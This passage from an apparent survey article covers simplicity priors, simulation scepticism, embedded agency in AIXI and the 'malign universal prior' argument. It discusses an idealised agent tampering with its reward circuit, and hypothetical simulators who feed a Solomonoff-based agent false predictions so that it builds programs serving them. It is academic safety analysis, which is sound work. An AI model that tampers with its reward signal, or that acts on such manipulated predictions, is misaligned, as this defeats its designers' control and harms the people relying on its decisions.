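The sceptic can improve the vat hypothesis by adding that the scientists decided to give the brain orderly experiences. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Huemer takes up the question of why one couldn't compare the real world with a simulation of the real world. He grants that one can choose an extra assumption so that the vat hypothesis entails the evidence. But in his paper he argues that this only turns a low likelihood into a low prior, because

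P(vat and orderly experience) = P(vat) × P(orderly experience, given vat)

With invented numbers, the comparison looks like this:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of orderly experience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Vat, experiences unspecified | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Vat, orderly experiences specified | 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.0000005 |

The odds are 500,000 to one in favour of the real world over either version of the vat hypothesis. The broad version includes the more specific one, so we shouldn't add their priors. Likewise, in Solomonoff induction, an assumption that merely describes the data takes as many bits to state as it saves.

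Vogel and Huemer therefore use simplicity differently. Vogel's deception is designed to give the same experiences as the real world, so the likelihoods are equal and simplicity must favour the real world through the prior. In Huemer's argument, the two hypotheses are about equally simple, and likelihood favours the real world. The sceptic can avoid Huemer's objection only by finding a deception that predicts orderly experience without a special assumption that experience will be orderly.

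Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, asks how much we can infer from the prior if every hypothesis fits the evidence perfectly. He arranges the possibilities in levels. At level 1 nobody ever builds a realistic simulation, at level 2 someone builds one, at level 3 its inhabitants build another inside it, and so on. The levels have no upper limit, so by the normalisation argument from the second section, their probability must eventually fall as they become more complex. If only complexity matters, level 1, the simplest, should get the most probability.

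Bradley doubts that this helps much, because all the simulated possibilities together will be more probable than the real world. Whether they are depends on how fast the probability falls from one level to the next. If each level has 90 per cent of the probability of the one before, level 1, the real world, gets only 10 per cent of the total. If each level needs ten more bits, and so has 1/1,024 of the probability of the one before, level 1 gets 99.9 per cent. Bradley's argument doesn't determine the rate, and the universal prior does so only once someone has chosen a universal machine.

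Deception hypotheses also leave more details open. With one universe, there are two possibilities: Newton's laws hold or they fail. With a simulated universe inside a real one, there are four, because the laws can hold or fail in each. If the one-universe and two-universe hypotheses have the same total probability, and each divides it evenly among its versions, then each two-universe version is half as probable as each one-universe version. But this division doesn't reduce the total probability of the two-universe hypothesis, so it doesn't answer a sceptic who claims only that we are in some simulation.

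### Why should the simpler explanation be true?

Even if a real world explains our experience more simply than deception does, the sceptic can ask why that makes it more likely to exist. James Beebe (2009) argues in *The Abductivist Reply to Skepticism* that most attempts to answer the sceptic by inference to the best explanation fail, and that only rationalist versions, which justify such inference without relying on experience, avoid the fatal objections.

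We can't answer the sceptic by pointing out that simple theories have often succeeded in science, because our evidence for this comes from instruments, experiments and written records, and the sceptic doubts that any of these exist. Beebe concludes that abductivists might have a chance if they can explain how anyone could know facts about probability a priori.

Huemer thinks we must know some probabilities a priori, or we couldn't know any at all. Suppose someone flips a coin a hundred times and infers that it is fair. This inference assumes that the flips support the conclusion, and that assumption is a judgement about probability. Nobody can observe a probability directly, and if the judgement rests on a further inference, that inference needs another judgement of the same kind. To avoid an endless regress, some judgements about probability must be justified a priori.

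If this argument is sound, it shows that we need a starting point, but not that the starting point must favour simplicity. Huemer's own starting point includes the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to prefer one. The principle can produce contradictory answers. Suppose a car takes between one and two hours to travel 100 miles. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that the journey takes under an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles an hour are equally likely, it is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed explains the duration, but he admits he has no complete rule for choosing. He puts the burden on the sceptic to find an equally natural way of dividing the possibilities that makes the vat likely.

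He adds that the sceptic gains little from doubting all judgements of probability. If nobody can say how probable it is that a table exists, it doesn't follow that its existence is improbable or that believing in it is unjustified.

Dominance, the best defence of the universal prior, doesn't fill this gap because it guarantees only good prediction. As the previous section explained, an agent can predict well while being wrong about whether its world is simulated. To favour the real-world hypothesis, an abductivist needs a reason to think that simplicity is connected with truth as well as with good prediction.

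### Is a simulated world a deception?

Huemer allows that someone might find an unfamiliar mechanism that predicts experiences like ours and few others. He says we should take such a theory seriously, but as a new theory about reality, like Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves. Chalmers (2003) similarly argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their world, although its foundations are not what they expect.

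Chalmers breaks the simulation hypothesis into simpler claims. One is that computation underlies physics. If physicists discovered bits beneath electrons, they would conclude that electrons consist of bits, not that there are no electrons. Another is that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and many religious people believe this without doubting that they have hands. The third is that our minds are outside physical space but interact with it, much as Descartes thought. Chalmers argues that the simulation hypothesis amounts to these three claims plus the claim that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. Since none of these claims implies that tables don't exist, the simulation hypothesis doesn't either.

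Chalmers answers the objection that a simulation of something isn't the thing itself. He argues that a computation detailed enough to simulate physics has a part for every particle, so it could be what underlies physics, whatever hardware runs it and whatever its designers intended. He adds that the computation must also cause people's experiences in the right way, so a simulation with nobody connected to it is only a simulation.

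How long someone has been in the simulation also affects whether their beliefs are true. A lifelong inhabitant who thinks "I am in Tucson" is right, because she uses "Tucson" to refer to the simulated city she has always known. But if scientists connected someone yesterday and he now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino, he is wrong to think he is in Las Vegas, because he still means the city outside the simulation.

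Critics of abductivism often say that a computer simulation explains our experiences as simply as the real world does. Chalmers answers that the simple versions, in which a computer has always run our whole universe, aren't deceptions. A simulation that began yesterday, or that covers only one neighbourhood, would make many of our beliefs false. But he considers it less simple because it needs separate explanations for the present and the past, or for nearby and distant places. A speed prior might still favour the one-neighbourhood simulation, as it did the single room in the previous section.

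Vogel's ball example can be used to resist Chalmers. The record in the computer isn't round, so people who believe they are surrounded by round things seem to be mistaken. Chalmers replies that "round" refers to whatever property in the world causes our experiences of roundness. *Structuralism as a response to skepticism* (Chalmers 2018) develops this view, on which physical things are whatever plays a certain structural role. Chalmers also cites thought experiments by Brad Thompson, including a world where everything is twice as big as it is here. People there who say "one metre" refer to what we call two metres, and they aren't mistaken. A critic can accept this and still object that things in the doubled world have shapes and the computer's record doesn't.

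In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), Chalmers replies to three commentators on his book *Reality+*. Two of them, Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, reject his claim that objects in a simulation are real. Peacocke also disputes Chalmers's claim that we can't know that we aren't in a simulation.

Another criticism concerns whether simulated people are conscious. Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that if panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter) or a related view is true, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat. Simulated people without brains outside the computer might then have no experiences, in which case anyone who believed they were conscious would be wrong. Chalmers leaves open whether computation is enough for consciousness, but he notes that we can doubt whether other people have minds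 even if nobody is in a simulation.

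## Can the agent find itself in the world it infers?

A person who has spent her whole life in a simulation can think of herself as one of its inhabitants. She can look at her hands and work out that a blow to the head would stop her thinking. Solomonoff induction and AIXI cannot represent themselves this way, because each of their hypotheses describes something outside them that produces their percepts.

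In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suspect that the game is simulating the player. Researchers call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it is trying to model. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, such an agent needs a model that fits inside the world it describes, and it must reason about itself as another physical system, made of parts that can be modified.

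### Why no hypothesis contains the agent

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. If a program computed a world in which some machine did so, we could run the program and read the machine's predictions, which would make them computable. So no evidence could convince AIXI that its world contains AIXI.

Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl needs roughly t × 2^l steps per cycle, so it is too slow to be one of the programs it considers. If l is 1,000, it exceeds the limit of t steps by a factor of about 10^301.

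The gap is often harmless because AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input. They don't need to compute how AIXI chooses those actions, so only the rest of the world has to be computable.

AIXI has trouble when the world responds to something about the agent other than its actions. Nate Soares gives the example of a negotiating partner who can read the agent's code. A human in the agent's place might want to commit visibly to a bargain by changing how they think, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which its way of thinking affects anything. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, replies that such situations almost never occur, and that people would also do badly if a doctor treated them only when a brain scan showed a particular pattern.

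### Dropping an anvil on one's own head

In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger argues that these limits make AIXI a poor ideal for any physical agent, even one with unlimited computing power. He says Solomonoff induction treats the world as a "qualia factory", a complicated machine for producing the agent's experiences.

His best-known example is the anvil problem. Suppose AIXI controls a robot, receives rewards for scientific discovery, and designs its own experiments. In one of them, it drops an anvil on its own head. It compares only the percepts and rewards that could come next, and doesn't consider that its experiences might end.

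Bensinger argues that the agent wouldn't expect to die even if its programs could halt. Suppose the shortest program that fits the camera's feed takes 1,300 bits, and an instruction to halt when an anvil fills the picture takes 30 more. Both programs fit every percept so far, so the agent favours the one that never halts by 2^30, or about a billion to one. The agent can't correct this from experience, because its percepts have never ended.

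An anonymous AIXI specialist replied that there is no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving black frames with the worst possible reward forever. AIXI already has hypotheses that predict such frames. It might drop the anvil before it learns that this is dangerous, but so might any other learner, including a human. To avoid the danger, the agent has to know how its percepts depend on its actions, which doesn't require understanding its own algorithm.

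The reply shows that AIXI can represent something equivalent to its destruction. Whether AIXI would expect it depends on the bridge rule. A program that computes the robot's world also computes the anvil crushing the camera. If the bridge rule reads the charges in the light sensor and the reward circuit, and the crushed circuits hold no charge, the program prints black frames and zero rewards without any extra instruction. A different bridge rule might print the same percepts until the anvil lands and different ones afterward.

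The universal prior also gives some weight to the possibility that the agent's percepts will stop, because some programs print the stream so far and then nothing more. Wyeth suggests treating these programs as hypotheses about death, with a reward of zero from then on. This makes the agent cautious only if it expects more than zero from staying alive. If it expects an average reward of -0.2 per cycle, it should prefer being destroyed by the anvil to staying alive.

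Bensinger also complains that AIXI maximizes only its reward signal, so it will tamper with the circuit that registers rewards once it finds it. He adds that AIXI will see no reason to upgrade its hardware, because it doesn't regard its thinking as something the hardware does. The specialist accepts that AIXI might tamper with its rewards, but thinks its designers could discourage this for a long time, as parents discourage children from dangerous things. On upgrades, the specialist says that a chip able to run AIXI needs none, and that AIXI could still learn to improve the rest of the robot. This is true of the ideal agent, but any agent that someone actually builds will have a chip worth upgrading.

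### Learning from pain and damage

Wyeth reports that Hutter has always denied that AIXI would drop the anvil on itself. For most of history, people believed their minds were separate from their bodies, yet they mostly kept themselves alive.

One reason is that injuries hurt. Engineers could imitate pain by lowering the robot's reward whenever its body is at risk. The agent would receive these signals long before it understood them and would learn to avoid whatever causes them. Reducing a positive reward would be safer than making it negative, since negative rewards could make its own end look attractive to the agent.

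A commenter on Wyeth's proposal pointed out that people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally. This suggests that humans haven't solved the anvil problem by reasoning alone. Reasoning might still be able to solve it, and Wyeth describes a version of AIXI that might learn about the danger from harmless damage.

Suppose engineers put electrodes into the robot's computer and make it raise its left arm when AIXI chose to raise the right. The obvious way to extend AIXI to this case is to have it accept the recorded action and continue from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a game from a friend who has been playing badly, where you learn nothing about the rules from the friend's mistakes. An agent that works this way learns nothing about its own computer from the electrodes.

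Wyeth's version instead uses its past percepts to work out what it would have chosen at each step. It then compares those choices with what it sees its arms do. Normally they match, but they diverge when the engineers interfere, in ways that depend on the computer's physics. The agent therefore gives more weight to hypotheses in which events inside the computer can change the robot's movements. If a small electrode can disrupt its actions for a minute, the agent can infer that an anvil might disrupt them permanently.

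Wyeth proves that this agent handles interference as well as an ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of its environment. He extends the argument from electrodes to anvils only informally. He also notes an unsolved problem for realistic versions, which can only approximate the best action. As such an agent gets more computing power, it may mistake its earlier, poorer choices for interference.

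### Would the agent decide that its choices change nothing?

Paul Christiano described the opposite danger in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011). He argued that an agent built on AIXI's principles would learn physics, find that physics already explains its behaviour, and conclude that its choices have no effect.

He imagines the agent's computer in an indestructible box with one wire bringing percepts in and another carrying actions out. The laws and starting conditions of the universe have a short description, and specifying the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits. Several kinds of program then fit everything the agent has seen:

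| Program | What happens to the agent's chosen action | Length compared with "physics only" |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | The program ignores it, and the simulated computer produces the signal on the outgoing wire | – |
| Physics with control | The program puts it on the outgoing wire | About 10,000 bits longer |
| Physics with a password | The program ignores it, unless the agent outputs one particular string and so earns a huge reward | Perhaps 100 bits longer |

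The first two programs make the same predictions about what actually happens, because the simulated computer chooses the same actions as the real one. They differ in what they predict would happen if the agent did something else. In the physics-only program, a different action by the agent would change nothing, and the agent favours this program by 2^10,000 to one.

An agent certain that its actions didn't matter would have no reason to choose one over another. Christiano thinks the real agent would act on slightly longer programs in which its actions do matter. His example of a password is a 19-bit string, and the 100 bits in the table is a guess at how much a password lengthens the program. On that guess, the password program has 2^9,900 times the weight of the one in which the agent controls the wire. The agent would try the password, find that it earns nothing, and move on to another.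 There are more than half a million 19-bit strings, and even far longer ones would add little length compared with 10,000 bits.

Wyeth objects that AIXI receives its actions as input. A program doesn't have to explain them, so using the input should always be simpler than deriving the actions from physics. But Christiano's programs already receive the actions as input. The 10,000 bits in his example mainly specify where in the physical world those actions take effect, and a program needs this information even when it is given the actions.

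Wyeth's objection is stronger if the agent's model covers only its surroundings. A program for the whole universe needs no extra bits for the agent's computer, because the laws and starting conditions produce it. A model of one room would have to include the computer's code and memory. If these take 50,000 bits, a program that instead takes the actions as input and uses 10,000 bits to connect them to the wire is 40,000 bits shorter. Christiano says the same problem arises with local models. That seems right mainly when the agent can see its own hardware at work, since its model then has to include the computer anyway.

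AIXI, the ideal agent, also escapes the argument for a simpler reason. No program can compute its actions, so the physics-only program can't exist for it. In the discussion below *AIXI and Existential Despair*, one commenter argued that computable versions escape it too, because to predict what follows an action, such an agent would have to simulate itself simulating itself, endlessly. Christiano answered that he can't simulate himself either, yet he believes that his behaviour follows from physical law.

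Christiano allows that a limited agent might keep believing it controls the outgoing wire, because it can easily check that the signal on the wire matches its chosen actions but can check only a few of the predictions that physics makes about that signal. He considers this fragile, since a sensible reasoner should give some weight to the possibility that physics correctly predicts every signal, even if it can't check.

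Wyeth's other reply is that programs that predict the same reward for every action cancel out of the decision. If the physics-only program predicts a total reward of 5 whatever the agent does, it adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it can't change which one is best, however much weight it has. Christiano accepts this, but his argument rests on the password programs, whose predictions depend on what the agent does.

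Those might cancel too, because for every program that rewards a string there is another that punishes it, but their weights would have to match extremely closely. If the punishing program is one bit longer, half of the rewarding program's weight remains, which is still 2^9,899 times the weight of the program in which the agent controls the wire. Christiano calls an exact cancellation outlandishly unlikely. Wyeth finds that claim unconvincing, but neither offers a proof.

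### Predicting one's own actions

The programs could predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, instead of receiving the actions as input. The universal prior then applies to the agent's whole history, as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs have equal weight. In the first, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of pressing a button and gets a reward of 1 if it does. In the second, it has a 10 per cent chance of pressing and gets nothing. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from pressing. Joint AIXI reasons that if it presses, it is probably in the world where it tends to press. This raises the first program's weight to 90 per cent and the expected reward to 0.9.

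Researchers had generally assumed that an agent of this kind would fail. Wyeth and Hutter checked this in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. They show that for some action sequences, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept does not converge to 1. Its probability for the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero, whereas under AIXI's ordinary prior that probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

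Rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to one removes the failure. The rescaled prior eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts keep coming. Together, the results imply that the original prior fails because it leaves probability on programs that print nothing more, not because it keeps predicting the wrong percept. In a sense, the agent keeps expecting its percepts to end.

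Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave in practice. No program can generate the troublesome actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them. They also leave open whether the rescaled version can learn environments that involve chance, and they give no limit on how long learning takes.

They think more highly of an approach that uses reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program could try to defeat the oracle by asking what the program itself will print and then printing the opposite, but the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. A version of AIXI with access to this oracle can be part of the worlds it considers. This version still needs unlimited computing power, although a computer can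 approach such an oracle's answers in the limit.

### Agents that resemble each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on reflective oracles to describe agents that live among other agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" containing both the agent and its environment, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even while the other agents learn and change. Reflective oracles make this possible when several such agents predict each other.

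The simplicity prior leads these agents to expect others to resemble them. Suppose a universe contains two agents, each with a 1,000-bit program. Describing both takes 2,000 bits if the programs have nothing in common, but if they are identical it takes only 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 for the instruction "run it twice". The prior therefore gives the universe with identical agents about 2^980 times as much weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

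This can change what the agent does. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if an agent assigns probability p to the other player making the same choice as it does, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, and p is 1 if the other player is an exact copy of the agent.

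Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is rational. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should take the action that would be the best news, so it should cooperate. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of an action matter, and since the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, it should defect. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side. But they prove only that the agents act almost optimally given their own beliefs, which can be wrong about the consequences of actions the agents never take.

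These agents can learn that the world contains something that behaves as they do. But they judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts one agent's sequence of actions and percepts, so a hypothesis about physics still needs a pointer and a bridge rule.

### Starting from the world

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to remove that requirement. Their hypotheses describe the universe as a physicist would, without giving any observer a special place. The agent knows its own source code and searches the universe for places where that code is running. The inputs the code receives there are the percepts the agent should expect if the hypothesis is true. The agent can more or less ignore a universe in which its code never runs.

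Kosoy explains the motivation in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. The program for this hypothesis already contains a pointer to the camera, so the exception might add only 20 bits, making it about a million times less likely than ordinary physics. In a hypothesis about the universe as a whole, the exception would also have to specify which camera matters. If that takes 300 bits, the odds against it rise to 2^320 to one.

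A defender of Solomonoff induction can reply that a million to one is unlikely enough, and that the agent will drop the hypothesis if nothing odd happens under the towel. Kosoy argues that the agent is too ready to believe that physics depends on what its camera sees. She also argues that a Cartesian agent can't make sense of its own origins, since its hypotheses are about its experiences and it had none before it existed. This second claim seems too strong if the agent's shortest program computes a whole world, because that program would also compute the building of the robot. The agent would still have no way to recognise the robot's computer as itself.

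Another objection is that the extra program length needed for pointers and bridge rules matters little, because the convergence theorem implies that an extra thousand bits add only a limited amount of error. Kosoy and Appel answer that extra bits can hurt a realistic learner far more. For example, an agent that is rewarded only for entering a 20-bit password, and learns nothing from wrong guesses, may need about a million attempts to learn those 20 bits.

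To search a universe for its own code, the agent needs a test for whether the universe is running a given program. Roughly, the test is whether the physical world would have to be different if the program's output were different. This works only if the agent is uncertain what the output will be. If it already knows that 2 + 2 is 4, every universe is consistent with that result, so every universe would count as running the sum. A calculator's display passes the test for a multiplication that nobody has worked out yet, while a sign with a number painted on it doesn't.

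According to Kosoy, ordinary probabilities can't express the kind of uncertainty this test needs. She and Appel use infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent makes no assumption about which one is right. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent too small to hold a complete model of the world.

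Kosoy illustrates the advantage with a stream in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits match nothing in the agent's prior. An ordinary Bayesian agent may fail to learn the rule, because the odd bits keep changing the weights of its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis about the even bits alone. Joint AIXI faces the same difficulty as the ordinary Bayesian agent in the copying environment, where the percepts follow a simple rule but the actions between them may not.

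The theory has the strange requirement that, roughly speaking, an agent never prefers a universe that runs fewer computations. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it ever experiences a red room or a green room. It may prefer red to green, but it must rank experiencing both at least as high as experiencing either one alone, and it can't rank experiencing neither above experiencing either one. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse, even if the copy suffers.

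Many people think some lives are worse than no life at all, which conflicts with the theory. Kosoy calls this conflict the strongest objection to the theory and says every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. The theory is still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains that agent.

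## Could simulators exploit an agent that trusts short programs?

An agent that uses Solomonoff induction may conclude that its world runs on a computer in a host world. In the earlier examples this did little harm, because the agent still predicted its percepts correctly. In a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, Paul Christiano argued that some simulators would have a reason to interfere. They could reproduce an agent's percepts exactly for years, then mislead it when it has an important decision to make.

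People who discuss this argument call a prior malign if it puts much of its weight on hypotheses containing agents who shape its predictions for their own ends.

### From a simple universe to a bad decision

Christiano's argument begins with a universe whose laws and starting conditions can be written as a very short program. Intelligent life evolves there, spreads, and survives long enough to understand the universe's physics completely. Its scientists realise that anyone who uses the universal prior gives some weight to the program for their universe, and that their own actions affect what this program predicts.

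The scientists next ask how such a program would read bits out of their universe. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a bit every hour, 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron. Because this program is long, it has little weight, and the scientists would instead look for places read by much shorter programs. They could write on many of these places at once.

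The scientists then search for people in other universes who make important decisions with the universal prior, simulate them, and write out what those people observe. As long as this output matches the people's real percepts, the program for the simple universe remains a candidate while many of its rivals are ruled out. Eventually one of these people asks what will happen if she takes a certain action, and the scientists write a false answer that leads her to do what they want. For example, if she is deciding which computer program to write and run next, they could get her to write one that serves them, or even one that contains them.

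It doesn't matter much if few civilisations behave like this, because even a rate of one in a thousand adds only about ten bits to the description. In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critical reply to his post, Christiano notes that a civilisation could decide at random, making the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent, and lose only about seven bits.

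### Four programs, one typist

Xu imagines using the universal prior to predict what someone will type next, and lists four programs that could do it.

| What the program simulates | Starting conditions | Finding the typing |
|---|---|---|
| The typist and the immediate surroundings | Very long, since they include the state of a brain | Short |
| The whole Earth | Very long | Longer |
| Our universe from its beginning | Much shorter | Very long |
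| Another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours | Possibly shorter still | Possibly shorter, if the inhabitants single out the typist |

The first two programs have to describe a brain or a planet in detail, while the third computes both from a simple beginning. Xu thinks the third could well be shorter than the first two, even though it needs a complicated procedure to find one person's typing in a whole universe. The fourth program could be even shorter if the other universe is simpler than ours.

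He compares this detour to a trick in a deliberately awkward programming language. Every character of an instruction must appear ten times in a row, but the language has a command that runs any text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is to spell out that command and write the rest in Python. If the awkward language had some safety feature that Python lacks, nearly every short program would bypass it. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts a person's typing may do so by simulating a universe whose inhabitants have aims of their own.

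### How many bits do the simulators need?

Xu makes a rough estimate of the program length for a universe that runs Conway's Game of Life. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the rules in 6 bytes in one language. He guesses that a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square, which takes 8 bytes, could give rise to intelligent life. He allows another 2 bytes to specify which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

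The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Small patterns in the Game of Life can grow forever, but evolving scientists would take much more than that. The rules' length also depends on the programming language. They take 6 bytes in the one used here, but 32, 39 or 96 in others.

Xu answers the second problem by arguing that the simulators can choose their targets. They can concentrate on people whose universal machine happens to give the simulators' universe a short description, and ignore empty planets, dust clouds and people with nothing important to decide. Christiano and Xu call the resulting advantage the anthropic update.

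Suppose only one part in 2^200 of the universal prior's weight falls on the percept streams of suitable decision-makers. The simulators can imitate the universal prior but leave out every other stream, and so give each remaining stream 2^200 times the weight. A stream that would otherwise take 1,300 bits to specify then takes 1,100. If it takes 150 bits to specify the simulators' universe, their willingness to do this and the place where they write, the total is 1,250 bits, and their program outweighs the direct one by a factor of 2^50. In general, the simulators' program outweighs the direct one if choosing their targets saves more bits than it takes to specify the simulators.

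Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save only 30 to 40 bits, too few to offset 128. But he also estimates that an important decision-maker's percepts contain at least a megabyte of information, about eight million bits, showing that she exists, uses the universal prior and has something important to decide. He admits that this reasoning may be backwards.

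A saving of eight million bits looks too high. The saving can't exceed the length of the shortest program for any one suitable decision-maker, because her stream is part of the weight that the simulators keep. Hutter's estimate for our physics was 160,000 bits, with about a hundred more to locate a person. The saving could reach millions of bits only if chance events in the history of every such decision-maker take millions of bits to specify. But a few hundred bits would be enough for the argument if the simulators' universe is as simple as Xu thinks.

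### Can the simulators know where to write?

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises the more basic difficulty that the inhabitants of a computed universe can study its laws but can't observe what the program prints, because nothing in their universe depends on its output. Suppose a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which prints a 0, a 1 or nothing. There are 3^80 possible sets of instructions, about 10^38, and no experiment inside the universe can give evidence for one set over another. A region that looks special to the inhabitants may have no connection with the output. On this view, intelligence and effort can't help the simulators, because they have no evidence about the output.

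Christiano replies that the simulators don't have to know the output rule. They only have to control outputs that are simpler to read than a camera's recording. If our universe ran on the Game of Life, that recording would be an irregular pattern of cells on a moving hard drive, and the rule for reading it would be extremely long. He expects far more weight to fall on rules that read something a powerful civilisation can control, such as the most energetic events in the universe or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. The civilisation could also build a quadrillion cameras. It would use many of these channels at once and never find out whether any of them worked.

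Christiano concedes that the original camera has some advantages, since it comes earlier in history, when a search has less to sort through. His critic argues that the simulators' guesses can be no better than the true distribution of output rules, so guessing gives them no edge. Christiano challenges the critic to describe a plausible rule for reading out a camera's bits that is at least as simple as any rule Christiano can find for reading something the civilisation controls. Neither offers a calculation for a realistic universe.

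### Predictoria and Adversaria

In 2025 Wei Dai and Cole Wyeth compared the two kinds of program part by part. They call the agent's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument because Adversaria's program also has to find Predictoria's planet, so adding Adversaria seemed only to make the explanation longer.

Dai's reply, which Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), assumes that both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria's inhabitants build a trillion full-scale replicas of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The replicas and nanobots don't lengthen the program, because they result from running Adversaria's laws forward. Each replica should therefore have about the same weight as the real Predictoria, and together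 they should have far more. (As with the copies in the fourth section, this holds only if a program can reach each replica without finding the whole group first.)

The simulators' decision to interfere adds little to the program's length for the same reason. A programmer who wanted a program to predict well for a billion steps and then lie would have to write the lie into it, but in Adversaria the inhabitants decide to lie, and their decision follows from the laws and starting conditions.

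Conversations with other researchers, particularly Sam Eisenstat, then persuaded Wyeth that Adversaria's pointer might be shorter. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its percepts go to anyone who reasons about them. They might be readings from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the program for the real Predictoria must specify that they come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Adversaria's program gets most of that information from the simulators' choice of what to simulate, since they only want to influence decision-makers.

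Here is a comparison with invented figures:

| What the program must specify | Real Predictoria (bits) | Predictoria simulated in Adversaria (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 700 | 700 |
| Starting conditions | 300 | 300 |
| Where to read the percepts | 300 | 200 |
| That a civilisation runs such simulations | 0 | 10 |
| Which moment it interferes | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,230 |

On these figures, the simulation has 2^70 times the weight of the real world until the simulators interfere. If the simulation's pointer also took 300 bits, the real world would have 2^30 times the weight of the simulation. Wyeth doesn't know which combination of pointer and physics would have more weight in practice. He thinks the simulation can't be far behind, because life pervades Adversaria and "intelligence" should therefore have a short description there.

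He still doubts the argument, because Adversaria has to meet many conditions:

- Its program must be short, and intelligent life must evolve in it. If the program contained a ready-made definition of intelligence, it could use that definition to find the real agent and leave Adversaria out.
- Life must evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time might be long.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
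- They need enormous computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with rival simulators whom they can't easily reason about.

Predictoria must also be computable and preferably simple, and the agent there must be able to reason about Adversaria.

If six such conditions each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being met, requiring all of them would add a penalty of about 20 bits, which a modestly shorter pointer could offset. The conditions are a more serious problem for the argument if one of them is impossible, or if meeting one makes another much harder. For example, the universes with the shortest programs may be the ones where life takes longest to appear.

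### Why the danger should fade

Wyeth also argues that an agent should worry less about interference as time passes. Different simulations depart from the real world at different moments, and an agent that takes the threat seriously has to spread its belief over those moments. It should give more weight to moments with short descriptions, and there are few of these. At most 2^20 moments, about a million, can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. Even if the agent watches for centuries at 60 frames a second, those moments add up to less than five hours of video. Each time one passes without interference, the agent can rule out the simulations that would have departed then.

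Dai had anticipated part of this. He pointed out that the simulators could stop a simulation after interfering and use the same computer to run a new copy from a point before any interference. The simulations then wouldn't lose weight relative to the real world over time.

This can prolong the threat, but not forever. All the pointers into Adversaria together can't outweigh the program for Adversaria, and each departure date needs a different simulation, so the weight left for later departures must shrink towards zero. It may shrink extremely slowly, however, and Wyeth accepts that fear of Adversaria could influence the agent for many years, especially around important moments.

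### How can a few errors matter if the total is limited?

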